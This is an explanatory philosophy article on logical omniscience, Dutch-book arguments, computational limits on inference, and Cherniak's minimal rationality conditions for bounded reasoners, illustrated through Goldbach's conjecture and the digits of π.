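# Minimal Rationality and Feasible Inference as Standards for Bounded Reasoners

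## Why no finite reasoner can draw every consequence of its beliefs

Minimal rationality and feasible inference are ideas in the philosophy of reasoning about how much thinking we can fairly expect from a mind with limited time and memory. Much of logic and probability theory describes a reasoner without these limits, one that believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and no person or machine comes close to that. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called having such limits the "finitary predicament" and argued for a weaker standard in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Other philosophers keep the strong standard as an ideal, and some hold that how much thinking rationality requires depends on the time and effort the thinking takes. More recently, researchers have tried to describe what good beliefs about mathematical claims look like before those claims are proved.

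Suppose a woman accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic, which govern zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Someone asks her whether they imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (8 = 3 + 5, 20 = 7 + 13), and she doesn't know. Christian Goldbach proposed the conjecture in a letter to Leonhard Euler in 1742, and it was still open in April 2025, when *Gridbach* (Alvy, 2025) described a distributed computing project that checks even numbers against it.

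Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic and understand Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, without knowing whether the axioms settle it. If the conjecture is false, the axioms imply that it is false, because some even number is a counterexample and a finite calculation with smaller primes would show this. If it is true, the axioms may or may not be strong enough to prove it, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that axioms of this kind cannot prove some truths about numbers.

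### Deductive closure

A set of beliefs is deductively closed when it contains every logical consequence of its members. Even one belief has infinitely many consequences. Under deductive closure, anyone who believes that snow is white must also believe that snow is white or grass is red, that snow is white or grass is red or the moon is square, and so on.

Most consequences of any belief are too long to state. A person who recited ten symbols a second for all of an eighty-year life, about 2.5 billion seconds, would get through some 25 billion symbols. A finite alphabet yields only finitely many sentences of that length or less, so all but finitely many of the belief's consequences are longer than anything she could say in her lifetime.

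This argument is weaker than it looks, because people believe many things they have never put into words, such as that 4,000,017 is larger than 4,000,016. A finite rule can account for infinitely many such beliefs, and a generous account of belief could credit a person with every sentence she would accept at once on hearing it. But she would neither accept nor reject Goldbach's conjecture on hearing it, even though it is one short sentence. The obstacle there is the amount of inference separating the sentence from the axioms.

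That distance can be very great. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, the company's AI system. According to the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Reading it at a line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the agency that the computer had accepted the proof but that he did not yet understand it himself.

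Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can correctly determine, for every sentence, whether it follows from axioms such as those of arithmetic. A reasoner who accepts those axioms could write out proofs one after another, and she would eventually reach a proof of Goldbach's conjecture if one exists. If neither the conjecture nor its negation has a proof, she would search forever, and at no point could she tell from the search that no proof exists.

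Simpler logics do have such a routine, but it can take too long to run. To test whether a set of beliefs is consistent, one can draw up a truth table, with a row for each way the claims involved could be true or false, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. Each additional claim doubles the number of rows. *Resource Bounded Agents*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Cherniak's example of 140 logically independent beliefs, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years to check. The truth table for these beliefs has 2<sup>140</sup> rows, or about 1.4 tredecillion, a number with 43 digits. The article gives this figure but mistakenly describes it as the number of pairs of beliefs, when 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. To finish in 20 billion years, the machine would have to check about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> rows every second.

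### Certainty about every theorem

Replacing belief with degrees of belief does not solve the problem, because the laws of probability do not allow the woman to give Goldbach's conjecture a credence of, say, 0.9 and revise it as she learns more.

Credences are coherent when they obey those laws. Suppose that A implies B. Then B is true in two kinds of case: those in which A is true, and those in which B is true without A. The probability of B is the sum of the two, and since the second part can't be negative,

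Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

A coherent reasoner must be at least as confident of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself. For everyday implications this is sensible, since nobody should think rain and wind more likely than rain. But a theorem follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of every theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Coherence therefore reintroduces deductive closure through a condition usually called logical omniscience, which is certainty of all logical truths and of all the consequences of whatever one is certain of.

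*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, and you haven't calculated it. Thinking alone would settle the digit but not the coin toss. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about the digit.

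Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1. If φ is false, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies its negation, and the reasoner must give φ probability 0. Most people without a computer would say the probability is about 0.1, because there are ten digits and they know of no reason to favour any of them. That answer is incoherent whatever the digit is, as is any other probability strictly between 0 and 1.

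There seem to be better and worse ways of being unsure about the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that we would distrust the reasoning of someone who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is a 9. They credit the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1967, with the idea that a reasoner with nothing else to go on should match its credence to how often similar claims are true. We can't use coherence to distinguish better from worse here, because it rules out being unsure about π at all.

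I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950. An obvious repair, which appears in the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 work among others, is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This rule does not count the woman as irrational for not knowing about Goldbach's conjecture, but it does not specify what her credences should be while she suspects a connection and has no proof of it.

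### Betting against a reasoner

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. Frank Ramsey gave a version of it in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti another in 1937. The argument treats a credence as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and someone whose credence in the sentence is 0.5 regards 50 cents as a fair price for buying or selling the share.

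Suppose a man has credence 0.5 in a sentence and 0.6 in its negation. A bettor sells him one share in each for a total of $1.10, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so he gets back $1 and loses 10 cents. If his credences were 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor could buy both shares from him for 90 cents and collect $1. Only credences that add up to 1 protect him from both losses. A set of bets that he considers individually fair but that together guarantee him a loss is called a Dutch book.

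To win here, the bettor needed to know only that the sentence and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Other Dutch books take more logic. For example, the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes follows from Goldbach's conjecture in one step. Subtracting 3 from the odd number leaves an even number greater than 2, which by Goldbach is the sum of two primes. Suppose the woman has not noticed this and gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.7 and the three-primes claim 0.5. A bettor who has noticed sells her a Goldbach share for 70 cents and buys a three-primes share from her for 50. She has paid a net 20 cents, and there are three possible outcomes.

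| What is true | Her Goldbach share pays her | She owes on the three-primes share | Her net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| Only the three-primes claim | $0 | $1.00 | −$1.20 |
| Neither claim | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |

She would have made money in the fourth case, where Goldbach's conjecture is true and the three-primes claim is false, but the bettor knows that this case is impossible.

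The bettor has an even larger advantage with the digit of π. Suppose the woman's credences are 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and 0.9 that it isn't, which correctly add up to 1. A bettor with a computer can work out the digit in seconds. If it is a 7, he buys shares in φ from her at 10 cents and collects a dollar on each. If it isn't, he sells her shares in φ at 10 cents and never has to pay out. The digit is the same in every possible case, so she loses in all of them, and strictly by the definition this is also a Dutch book.

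The computer owner's bet against the woman feels like a bet on a coin by someone who has peeked, not like a Dutch book. The peeker's bet would have lost had the coin landed the other way, so nobody calls it a Dutch book or blames his victim's credences. The computer owner's bet could not have lost, but his advantage is much the same, because he knows a piece of mathematics that the woman doesn't. A bettor who knew all of mathematics could do this to anyone whose credence in any theorem fell short of 1. Someone who finds that unfair to the woman can restrict which bettors count, as Garrabrant and colleagues do by admitting only those whose strategies an efficient algorithm could produce.

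### How hard an inference can be

"Efficient" here has its technical meaning from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take. An efficient procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*². Exponential time means growth like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For an input of length 140, *n*² is 19,600 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is Cherniak's 1.4 tredecillion. Increasing the length by one adds 281 to the first figure and doubles the second.

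The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes two old problems that show how much the number of steps in a calculation can differ. Euclid's method determines whether two numbers share a factor by taking repeated remainders, and it never needs more than five times as many remainders as the smaller number has digits. For two 400-digit numbers, that is at most 2,000 remainders. Finding a factor of just one such number by trying divisors in turn might take around 10<sup>200</sup> divisions, even if one stops at the square root.

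P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. One example is deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that one can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find those proofs quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, compare such problems to a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Deciding whether a set of beliefs in propositional logic is consistent is a problem in NP. Finding a row of the truth table that makes all the beliefs true may take very long, but anyone who has the row can verify it quickly.

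co-NP is the mirror image: the class of problems for which a "no" has a quickly checkable proof. Whether a conclusion follows from one's beliefs, again in propositional logic, is in co-NP. One row that makes the beliefs true and the conclusion false is enough to show that it doesn't follow. To show that it does, one has to exclude every such row, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short enough to check quickly.

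Every problem in P is in both of the other classes. Whether P equals NP is an open question, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If the answer were yes, both consistency and propositional consequence could be decided in polynomial time. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a November post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that settling the question was "far out of reach for man or machine". According to Basu and Sabin, his colleague Scott Aaronson wrote the same week that he felt a proof that P ≠ NP was not far off.

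Checking consistency is not known to take exponential time. The Stanford article describes all known methods as at least exponential, but in October 2026 Anthropic, in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), claimed a method for a standard form of the problem whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, and OpenAI, another AI company, announced a similar result. Fortnow, writing about OpenAI's proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had not verified it but thought it safe to rely on. The running time he gives for it still grows faster than any polynomial. How well any of these growth rates measure what a particular person can work out in a limited time is a separate dispute.

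The woman has now missed three things. She could have seen in a minute that Goldbach's conjecture implies the three-primes claim. She could have calculated the digit of π by a routine method, but not by hand in an afternoon. Nobody could have told her how to settle Goldbach's conjecture itself. By the standard of coherence, all three are the same failure, but few people would judge her equally for each. This raises the question of which missed inferences count against a reasoner's rationality.

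## The view that full logical coherence remains the standard

On the strictest view, all three things the woman missed count against her rationality. People who hold it don't think she deserves blame for all of them. They judge her beliefs by the laws of probability, and judge separately how well she has done with the time and brain she has.

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave an early version of this view in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), a founding work of the modern logic of knowledge. His system makes every agent logically omniscient. According to the article *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, such an agent knows every tautology, however long it is and however little memory or time the agent has.

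Hintikka knew that people don't see everything that follows from what they know. He read his logic as a guide to which statements a person can defend. Suppose a man says he knows one thing but doesn't know whether another is true, when the first implies the second. He may not have noticed the implication. But if someone took him through the argument and he accepted every step, he would be irrational to keep claiming not to know. Hintikka called such a position "indefensible".

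This suits the three-primes claim, since the bettor who took the woman's money could have shown her the single step in a few seconds, leaving her no excuse for keeping her old credences. It suits Goldbach's conjecture much less well. If the axioms imply the conjecture, her position is already indefensible by Hintikka's formal definition, but nobody has an argument to show her. Hintikka gives a good reason to change one's mind on seeing a proof, and few people would deny that, but anyone who thinks she falls short before a proof exists needs a further reason.

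In 1991 Robert Stalnaker asked what could justify the idealization of logical omniscience, on which an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. It might be a simplification, as when a physicist ignores friction because the simpler case is easier to handle and close enough to the real one. (Cherniak compared ideal rationality with ideal gases and, more critically, with phlogiston.) Or it might describe a perfect reasoner as a standard for real ones. Stalnaker objected that the first justification removes thinking from the theory. An omniscient agent has nothing to compute or prove, so we can't make sense of it as processing information. Since that is not a harmless simplification in a theory of rational thought, a defender of omniscience does better to argue for it openly as a norm.

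### Ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that perfect rationality requires logical omniscience. He rejects the idea that this requirement is a side effect of the mathematics of probability and that we may ignore it when it is inconvenient.

The obvious objection, which he takes from Richard Foley, is that knowing every fact is an ideal too, yet we don't call someone irrational for not knowing the population of Peru. On this objection, we would need a reason to treat ignorance of a theorem differently.

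Smithies answers with a version of Descartes's demon. A demon that makes a woman see a garden that isn't there gives her a false belief but leaves her rationality intact. If it instead makes contradictions seem true to her, or makes her doubt that "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true, it damages her rationality. So a person can be rational while hugely wrong about the world, but not while hugely wrong about logic. Smithies admits that some philosophers don't share this intuition.

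Accepting that simple logical mistakes are irrational does not establish that rationality requires full logical coherence, because someone can reason correctly about "and" and still have no idea whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. An example from David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) is meant to close this gap. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger because she has no idea that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly has reasoned badly, because Cherry just lacks information. Christensen argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's would, in the limit, produce a logically omniscient reasoner. Such a reasoner could still lack factual information, such as where Kelly is.

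This argument is strong because, in standard (first-order) logic, every consequence of a set of beliefs has a proof made of steps about as small as the one Kelly missed. If missing one small step is a failure of rationality, it is hard to say why missing a thousand in a row is not.

Smithies also offers an explanation of why logic should be special. Our justification for beliefs about the world comes from experience, which can mislead us, whereas our justification for believing a logical truth, he says, comes from that truth itself. So everyone already has justification to be certain of every logical truth, with or without a proof.

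Smithies holds that people have justification to believe even theorems they haven't proved, so he has to explain why a proof is better than a lucky guess. He imagines two people who believe the same theorem, one because he has proved it and one because he guessed. Justification for the belief is available to both, but only the first believes it in a justified way, because his method is sensitive to whether a sentence is a theorem. The guesser could just as easily have picked a falsehood. On Smithies's account, a proof lets a person use a justification she already had.

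He argues only for logic, although he expects the argument to extend to other subjects we can know about without observation. If it extends to arithmetic, mathematicians in 1900 had as much justification for Fermat's last theorem as anyone has had since Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and lacked only a way to use it. Many readers will find this hard to accept. But anyone who thinks the proof created the justification has to explain why Kelly already had reason to draw her conclusion, though she hadn't drawn it either.

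### Betting the house on a proof

Christensen himself raised a difficulty for this view. Suppose he proves a fairly complex theorem, checks the proof several times, and is offered a bet that wins him a nickel if the proof is correct and loses him his house if it isn't. If the proof is correct, a coherent reasoner is certain of the theorem and accepts the bet, but a sensible person refuses because people who accept such bets eventually lose one.

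Smithies replies that there are two standards. Christensen should take the bet by the ideal standard and refuse it by the ordinary standard, which allows for human limitations. Both standards rank the options in the same order, but the ordinary one excludes whatever the person can't do on the basis of good enough reasoning, and the person should then take the best remaining option. Smithies borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gary Watson, who described a squash player so furious at losing that he might hit his opponent with the racquet. It would be best for the player to shake hands, but given his temper, the best he can reasonably do is leave the court.

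Christensen described a harder case in 2007. He has correctly proved his theorem when a trusted colleague tells him that somebody has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it reason badly without noticing, and its only symptom is sweaty palms, which he has. Staying certain would be dogmatic, but becoming less certain would make his credences incoherent, since coherence requires certainty in theorems. Christensen concluded that respect for logic is one ideal among several and must sometimes give way to others.

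Smithies disagrees. In his view, a fallible person who hears the colleague's news still has justification for certainty but cannot use it. A perfect reasoner, who never mistakes a falsehood for a theorem, could stay certain. Smithies accepts that she too might have good evidence that she had been drugged, and would then have to be certain of the theorem while doubting that she had reasoned to it properly. He thinks this combination is harmless, though it is an odd state for perfect rationality to require.

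### Norms that nobody can meet

Many people's first reaction to all this is that rationality can't demand the impossible. As an argument, it goes as follows:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then the woman ought to be logically omniscient.
2. If she ought to be logically omniscient, then she can be.
3. She can't be.
4. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

Premise 3 is safe, since most logical truths are too long for her even to state. (Smithies adds that no algorithm could generate them all, which is a slip. A program can list the truths of first-order logic, and only a test that works for every sentence is impossible.)

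Smithies argues against the step from "ought" to "can" using people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They can't give up the belief, but it is still irrational. One might reply that most people can avoid such beliefs, and that we set the standard by what people can normally do, just as we don't call anyone short-sighted for seeing less than a hawk. Smithies sees no reason why a requirement that still applies to one person who can't meet it should stop applying when nobody can.

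His more general reply is that judging a state is different from giving someone an order. A teacher can mark a translation as imperfect without telling the pupil to produce a perfect one. In Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort." William Alston, on whom Smithies draws, proposed dropping talk of obligation and treating rationality as a matter of better and worse, which removes premise 1. Richard Feldman kept the obligation and gave up premise 2, arguing that even a bad chef ought to make delicious food. Smithies thinks "ought" has two senses. In one it only states a standard, and in the other we can blame people for falling short. Premise 1 is true in the first sense and premise 2 in the second, but neither sense makes both true.

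This seems right as far as it goes, but it would protect any unattainable ideal, including knowing every fact. Carr argues in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* that factual omniscience fails as a norm for a reason other than being unattainable. Suppose it is raining and you are uncertain whether it is. If you ought to believe everything that is true, you ought to believe both that it is raining and that you are uncertain about it. But once you believed the first, the second would be false. Logical truths don't create this problem, because they stay the same whatever anyone believes.

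Carr, like Smithies, thinks that the ideal norms apply to actual human beings, who fail to meet them. To explain how norms can apply to people who can't meet them, she uses a standard theory of "ought" by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On this theory, you ought to do the best thing possible given the circumstances, which depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because, although the library's rules supply the ranking for both, the second also holds fixed that she is an hour away.

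Carr treats rationality in the same way. You ought never to forget any of your evidence, but if you do forget some, your credences ought to fit the evidence you remember. We get ideal norms when we hold none of a person's mental limitations fixed, and more forgiving norms when we hold some fixed.

### Where to draw a lower line

Carr's strongest argument is that anyone who prefers a more forgiving standard has to choose which limitations to forgive. We usually excuse people for having a limited memory and for calculating slowly, but not for racial bias, for delusions, or for thinking that they drive better than they do. Avoidability doesn't explain the difference, since many of the failings we don't excuse are about as universal as forgetting, and some that we do excuse, such as weakness at deduction, improve with practice. We expect anybody to infer A from "A and B", and we expect nobody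 to see at a glance that the axioms of arithmetic imply that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). There are many cases in between, with no obvious cut-off.

She concludes that where the line falls depends on convention or context. The ideal standard needs no line because it makes no allowances. She argues that if any facts about rationality don't depend on our customs, they are the facts about the ideal.

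Someone could accept all of this and still think we have reason to care more about ordinary standards than ideal ones, just as drivers have reason to care more about a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, which is a convention, than about the ideal of never endangering anyone. Carr accepts ordinary standards and thinks that both kinds of theory need each other. But she also holds that the ideal rules determine only the top of the ranking, and that convention orders what lies below. So if a perfect reasoner would be certain of Goldbach's conjecture, that alone doesn't settle whether 0.7 is a better credence for the woman than 0.9. Carr discusses Amartya Sen's remark that a hiker can compare the two mountains in front of her without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. She replies that ordinary standards are there to help us get nearer the truth, and that the best conventions for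 doing this turn into the ideal norms as we imagine people with fewer and fewer limitations.

### Whether a perfect reasoner would be omniscient

Both defences assume that logical omniscience belongs at the top of the ranking. Dogramaci (2018) denies this in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. He identifies two possible meanings of "ideally rational" and thinks neither helps.

It could mean "leaving out real-world limits", as when a physicist leaves out friction. This makes the theorist's work easier, but it gives us no reason to believe any absurd result the simplified theory produces. Smithies sets this meaning aside too.

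"Ideally rational" could also mean "obeying every norm of rationality without a single lapse". Such a person would be omniscient only if some norm of rationality told her to remember more, think faster or work through more proofs, and Dogramaci can't find one. Calculating as fast as possible would make her an ideally fast calculator, but not an ideally rational person. He compares it to relentlessly counting the jellybeans in every jar, which isn't something anyone ought to do. He admits that he has no deeper argument for this and is relying on our understanding of the word "rational".

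Dogramaci then has to explain what Kelly did wrong. He draws on Gilbert Harman, who held that we should avoid cluttering our minds with pointless consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese." On Dogramaci's version of this view, you must believe a consequence of what you know if you are, or ought to be, interested in it and it is either simple or one that you recognize. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could have found out in one simple step. She may believe other logical truths but doesn't have to. He argues that even if we all have justification to believe every logical truth, that justification is only a permission, and Smithies assumes without argument that a perfectly rational person will use every such permission.

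Christensen compares rationality to chess, where we admit that even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play. Dogramaci answers that a chess player must move when it is her turn, while a believer can decline to form a view.

The point about clutter counts against requiring us to believe infinitely many trivial things, but it leaves a narrower requirement in place. On the ideal view, as Carr describes it, a perfect reasoner must be certain of any theorem she has an attitude to. The woman is interested in Goldbach's conjecture and has a credence of 0.7 in it, so she does have an attitude to it.

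For cases like hers, Dogramaci relies on norms that he builds from Hacking's 1967 proposal. If you have considered a claim and are in a position to know it, your credence in it should be 1. If you have considered a set of claims and are in a position to know that exactly one is true, your credences in them should add up to 1. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, should divide all of her confidence between the two. Dogramaci also wants norms for changing one's mind. If you are less confident in B than in A, and you come to be in a position to know that A isn't true without B, you should use that knowledge to raise your credence in B or lower your credence in A. He thinks nobody is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof, so the woman may stay uncertain about Goldbach's conjecture.

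That is a much more believable verdict on her. But like Hacking's rule, the norms don't settle *how* uncertain she should be. Her credences in the ten possible digits of π have to add up to 1, but she can meet that requirement by giving 0.91 to 9 and 0.01 to each of the others, or by giving 0.1 to each. Dogramaci says he would like to add conditions that a credence must meet to count as rational, but that they are hard to find.

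He also leaves "simple consequence" undefined, apart from suggesting a list of familiar rules. Estrup's doctoral dissertation, *The problem of logical omniscience* (2025), asks which consequences a person can reach from what she explicitly accepts. Its logical framework models the computational resources her inferences require as she carries out a task using a strategy she chooses. Such a measure could replace the list of rules, but a further argument would be needed to show how many resources a rational person must use, and some philosophers think that depends on the stakes.

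### What coming closer to the ideal is worth

Julia Staffel gives a different reason to care about an ideal that nobody reaches. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that people benefit by degrees as they become less incoherent, even if they never become fully coherent.

Suppose a man has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.8 in its negation. These add up to 1.4, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the results if he moves halfway to that pair and then all the way. A bettor sells him one share in the claim and one in its negation. His inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between his credences and the truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false.

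| His credences in the claim and its negation | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | $0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | $0.20 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | $0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Going halfway cuts his sure loss in half and gives him three quarters of the gain in accuracy, whether the claim is true or false. The direction of the change also matters. He could become coherent and escape the sure loss by keeping 0.6 and cutting 0.8 to 0.4, but his inaccuracy would then rise from 0.40 to 0.72 if the claim were false.

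Dogramaci would say that accuracy is different from rationality, and Smithies gives an example of the difference. Suppose someone gives you 50 theorems and the negations of 50 others, all so complicated that you can't tell which are which. The ideal credence is 1 in each theorem and 0 in each negation. The reasonable response is to give every sentence 0.5, which puts you at a total squared distance of 25 from the ideal. Someone who sorts the sentences by blind guesswork and becomes certain might get lucky and match the ideal exactly, but nobody would call her more rational than you. Smithies concludes that we should measure how close a person's reasoning comes to ideal reasoning, not how close her credences come to ideal credences. Staffel's approach could survive the example if we judged methods by their average results, since a guesser will on average get about half of the sentences wrong,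 for a distance of about 50.

Averages don't help with a case that Carr discusses, in which a mathematician infers the four-square theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. His rule can't lead him from a truth to a falsehood, and it brings him closer to the ideal, yet most people would call his belief a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people can rely on one another's word only if they share a fairly small set of rules that others can check, so a community rejects many valid inferences. On her view, the second-best beliefs need not be the ones closest to the ideal. She suggests that we might read Staffel as proposing standards that we ought to adopt in place of our current ones.

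Also, only some reasoners can get the benefits Staffel describes. The man in the table only has to notice that a claim and its negation can't both be true to know which way to adjust his credences. But the woman would have to find out whether the axioms settle Goldbach's conjecture before she could bring her credence in it closer to the ideal one.

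## Cherniak's view that a believer must make some of the inferences open to it

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how well a creature has to reason to have beliefs at all, a question he phrases in his 1986 book of the same title as "How stupid can you be?" Smithies, Carr and Staffel instead assume that the people they discuss have beliefs, and ask how good those beliefs are.

The question interests Cherniak because of how people predict one another. In a Conan Doyle story, as Cherniak retells it, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire" while she is next door, then watches her run in and take the photograph from its hiding place. Few people would have thought of the trick, but anyone who hears the plan can see that it will work, because she wants the photograph to survive, thinks that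 fire would destroy it, and thinks there is a fire. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing trusts his life to the same kind of prediction, that the driver has seen him and doesn't want to run him over.

Some philosophers doubted that such predictions could amount to a serious theory. Donald Davidson held that strict laws exist only for physical events. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1971 that to predict what believers actually do, one has to stop talking about belief and look at their design or their physics. Cherniak thinks both assumed a believer who reasons perfectly. No human does, so on their assumption no claim about what a human believes is strictly true, and beliefs are at most "useful myths". Cherniak wants a weaker requirement that real people meet.

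### Believers who never reason and believers who always do

On what Cherniak calls the assent theory, a person believes exactly those statements that she would affirm, so having a belief takes no reasoning. Bertrand Russell held a version in which the affirming is a feeling of assent in the mind. On this theory, Holmes's opponent could believe that there is a fire and that fire destroys photographs, want the photograph more than anything, and stay in her chair. Holmes would have no reason to expect her to run into the room instead. He could predict only how she would answer if he asked her.

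Cherniak's *ideal general rationality condition* makes perfect reasoning a requirement for having beliefs. Under this condition, someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would do everything that is apparently appropriate, meaning every action that by her own beliefs would tend to satisfy her desires. Holmes's opponent is sometimes forgetful or careless, like everyone else, so she would have no beliefs or desires, and Holmes would have no basis for predicting her actions.

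Carelessness limits people's reasoning less than their finite memory and time do. Even a perfectly careful person would face these limits, which Cherniak calls the finitary predicament. He contrasts people with Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer, which never run out of memory or time. A creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the universe ran down would be in the same predicament, because its memory and time would still be finite.

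### What a believer must do

Cherniak's own requirement lies between these two. Under the *minimal general rationality condition*, someone with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. He derives his other conditions from this one.

Suppose a man believes that it is raining and that if it rains the dam will break. He knows that he is below the dam and would drown, and he doesn't want to die. If he never puts his first two beliefs together, he might leave the valley on a whim, but he can't leave because the dam is about to break. One lapse of this kind is only a mistake. But if he never drew a useful conclusion from anything we take him to believe, he would do nothing that depended on drawing such conclusions, and Cherniak says he would have no beliefs.

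Under the *minimal inference condition*, a believer therefore makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. (By a sound inference Cherniak means one whose conclusion follows from the beliefs.) To meet this condition, a believer has to be able to undertake some of the inferences that would be useful, and to succeed in some of those it undertakes. A man who spent the storm inferring only that it is raining and it is raining, and then adding further repetitions, would never make a logical mistake. Cherniak calls someone who can do only this a "heuristic imbecile" and denies that he has beliefs. Nor would a man have beliefs if he asked himself the right question, whether the dam will break, but could never answer it or any other question he asked. In practice the two abilities overlap, because completing a long proof requires choosing useful steps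 along the way.

Whether an inference is useful depends on the man's beliefs, not on the facts. If he wrongly thinks he lives on a hill, he has no reason to wonder about the dam, and it doesn't count against him that he never does.

The inferences don't have to be in words either. If someone's beliefs and desires make an action appropriate and cause them, in the right way, to do it, Cherniak counts this as concluding that the action is desirable. On this view, a small child who can't talk yet makes inferences too. Cherniak adds that most choices about what to think about happen by habit or instinct, since a creature that had to reason about what to reason about would never start reasoning.

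Under the *minimal consistency condition*, a believer must also eliminate some, though not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. This covers hidden inconsistencies as well as open ones. Someone who believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that the dam won't break has inconsistent beliefs, though no two of them contradict each other. The condition is again needed for prediction. If this person could hold any number of contradictory beliefs, knowing that he thinks the dam will break would give us no reason to expect him to run, because he might also think that it won't and act on that.

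A creature could do what all of these conditions require by accident. If dice decided what a machine did next, it would eventually do something appropriate to the belief that the dam is breaking, to the belief that the dam is safe, and to any other belief. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", under which a believer must also not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. His conditions also concern what a creature *would* do, so a lucky run of behaviour isn't enough to meet them.

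All of these are necessary conditions. Cherniak leaves open whether a creature that met them would have all the logical ability that belief requires.

### The argument by elimination

His main argument for the minimal condition proceeds by ruling out the alternatives:

1. We often succeed in predicting people by working out what they believe and want.
2. If having beliefs took no reasoning, knowing what people believe and want would predict nothing.
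3. If having beliefs took perfect reasoning, no finite creature would have any, and we would have nothing to predict from.
4. Having beliefs takes no reasoning, perfect reasoning or something in between.
5. So it takes something in between.

Cherniak thinks this also explains why the ideal condition has seemed so obvious. Philosophers noticed that a believer must be somewhat rational, didn't distinguish this from being perfectly rational, and took the argument against the assent theory as an argument for perfect rationality.

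Premise 4 can't be false, because "something in between" covers everything from almost nothing to almost everything, but this also makes the conclusion weak. Someone who made only one useful inference in his whole life would fall in between, and so would someone who missed only one. Cherniak's reason for premise 2 supports a slightly stronger conclusion, since he says a believer must at least be more likely than chance to do some of the appropriate things. That is still a very weak requirement, and elimination alone can't strengthen it.

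Premise 2 is also open to doubt. Holmes needs the assumption that people usually act on their beliefs, but it is less clear that he needs this to be part of what having a belief *is*. Someone who accepts the assent theory could learn from experience that people mostly draw the obvious conclusions, and so predict the opponent's behaviour as well as Holmes did.

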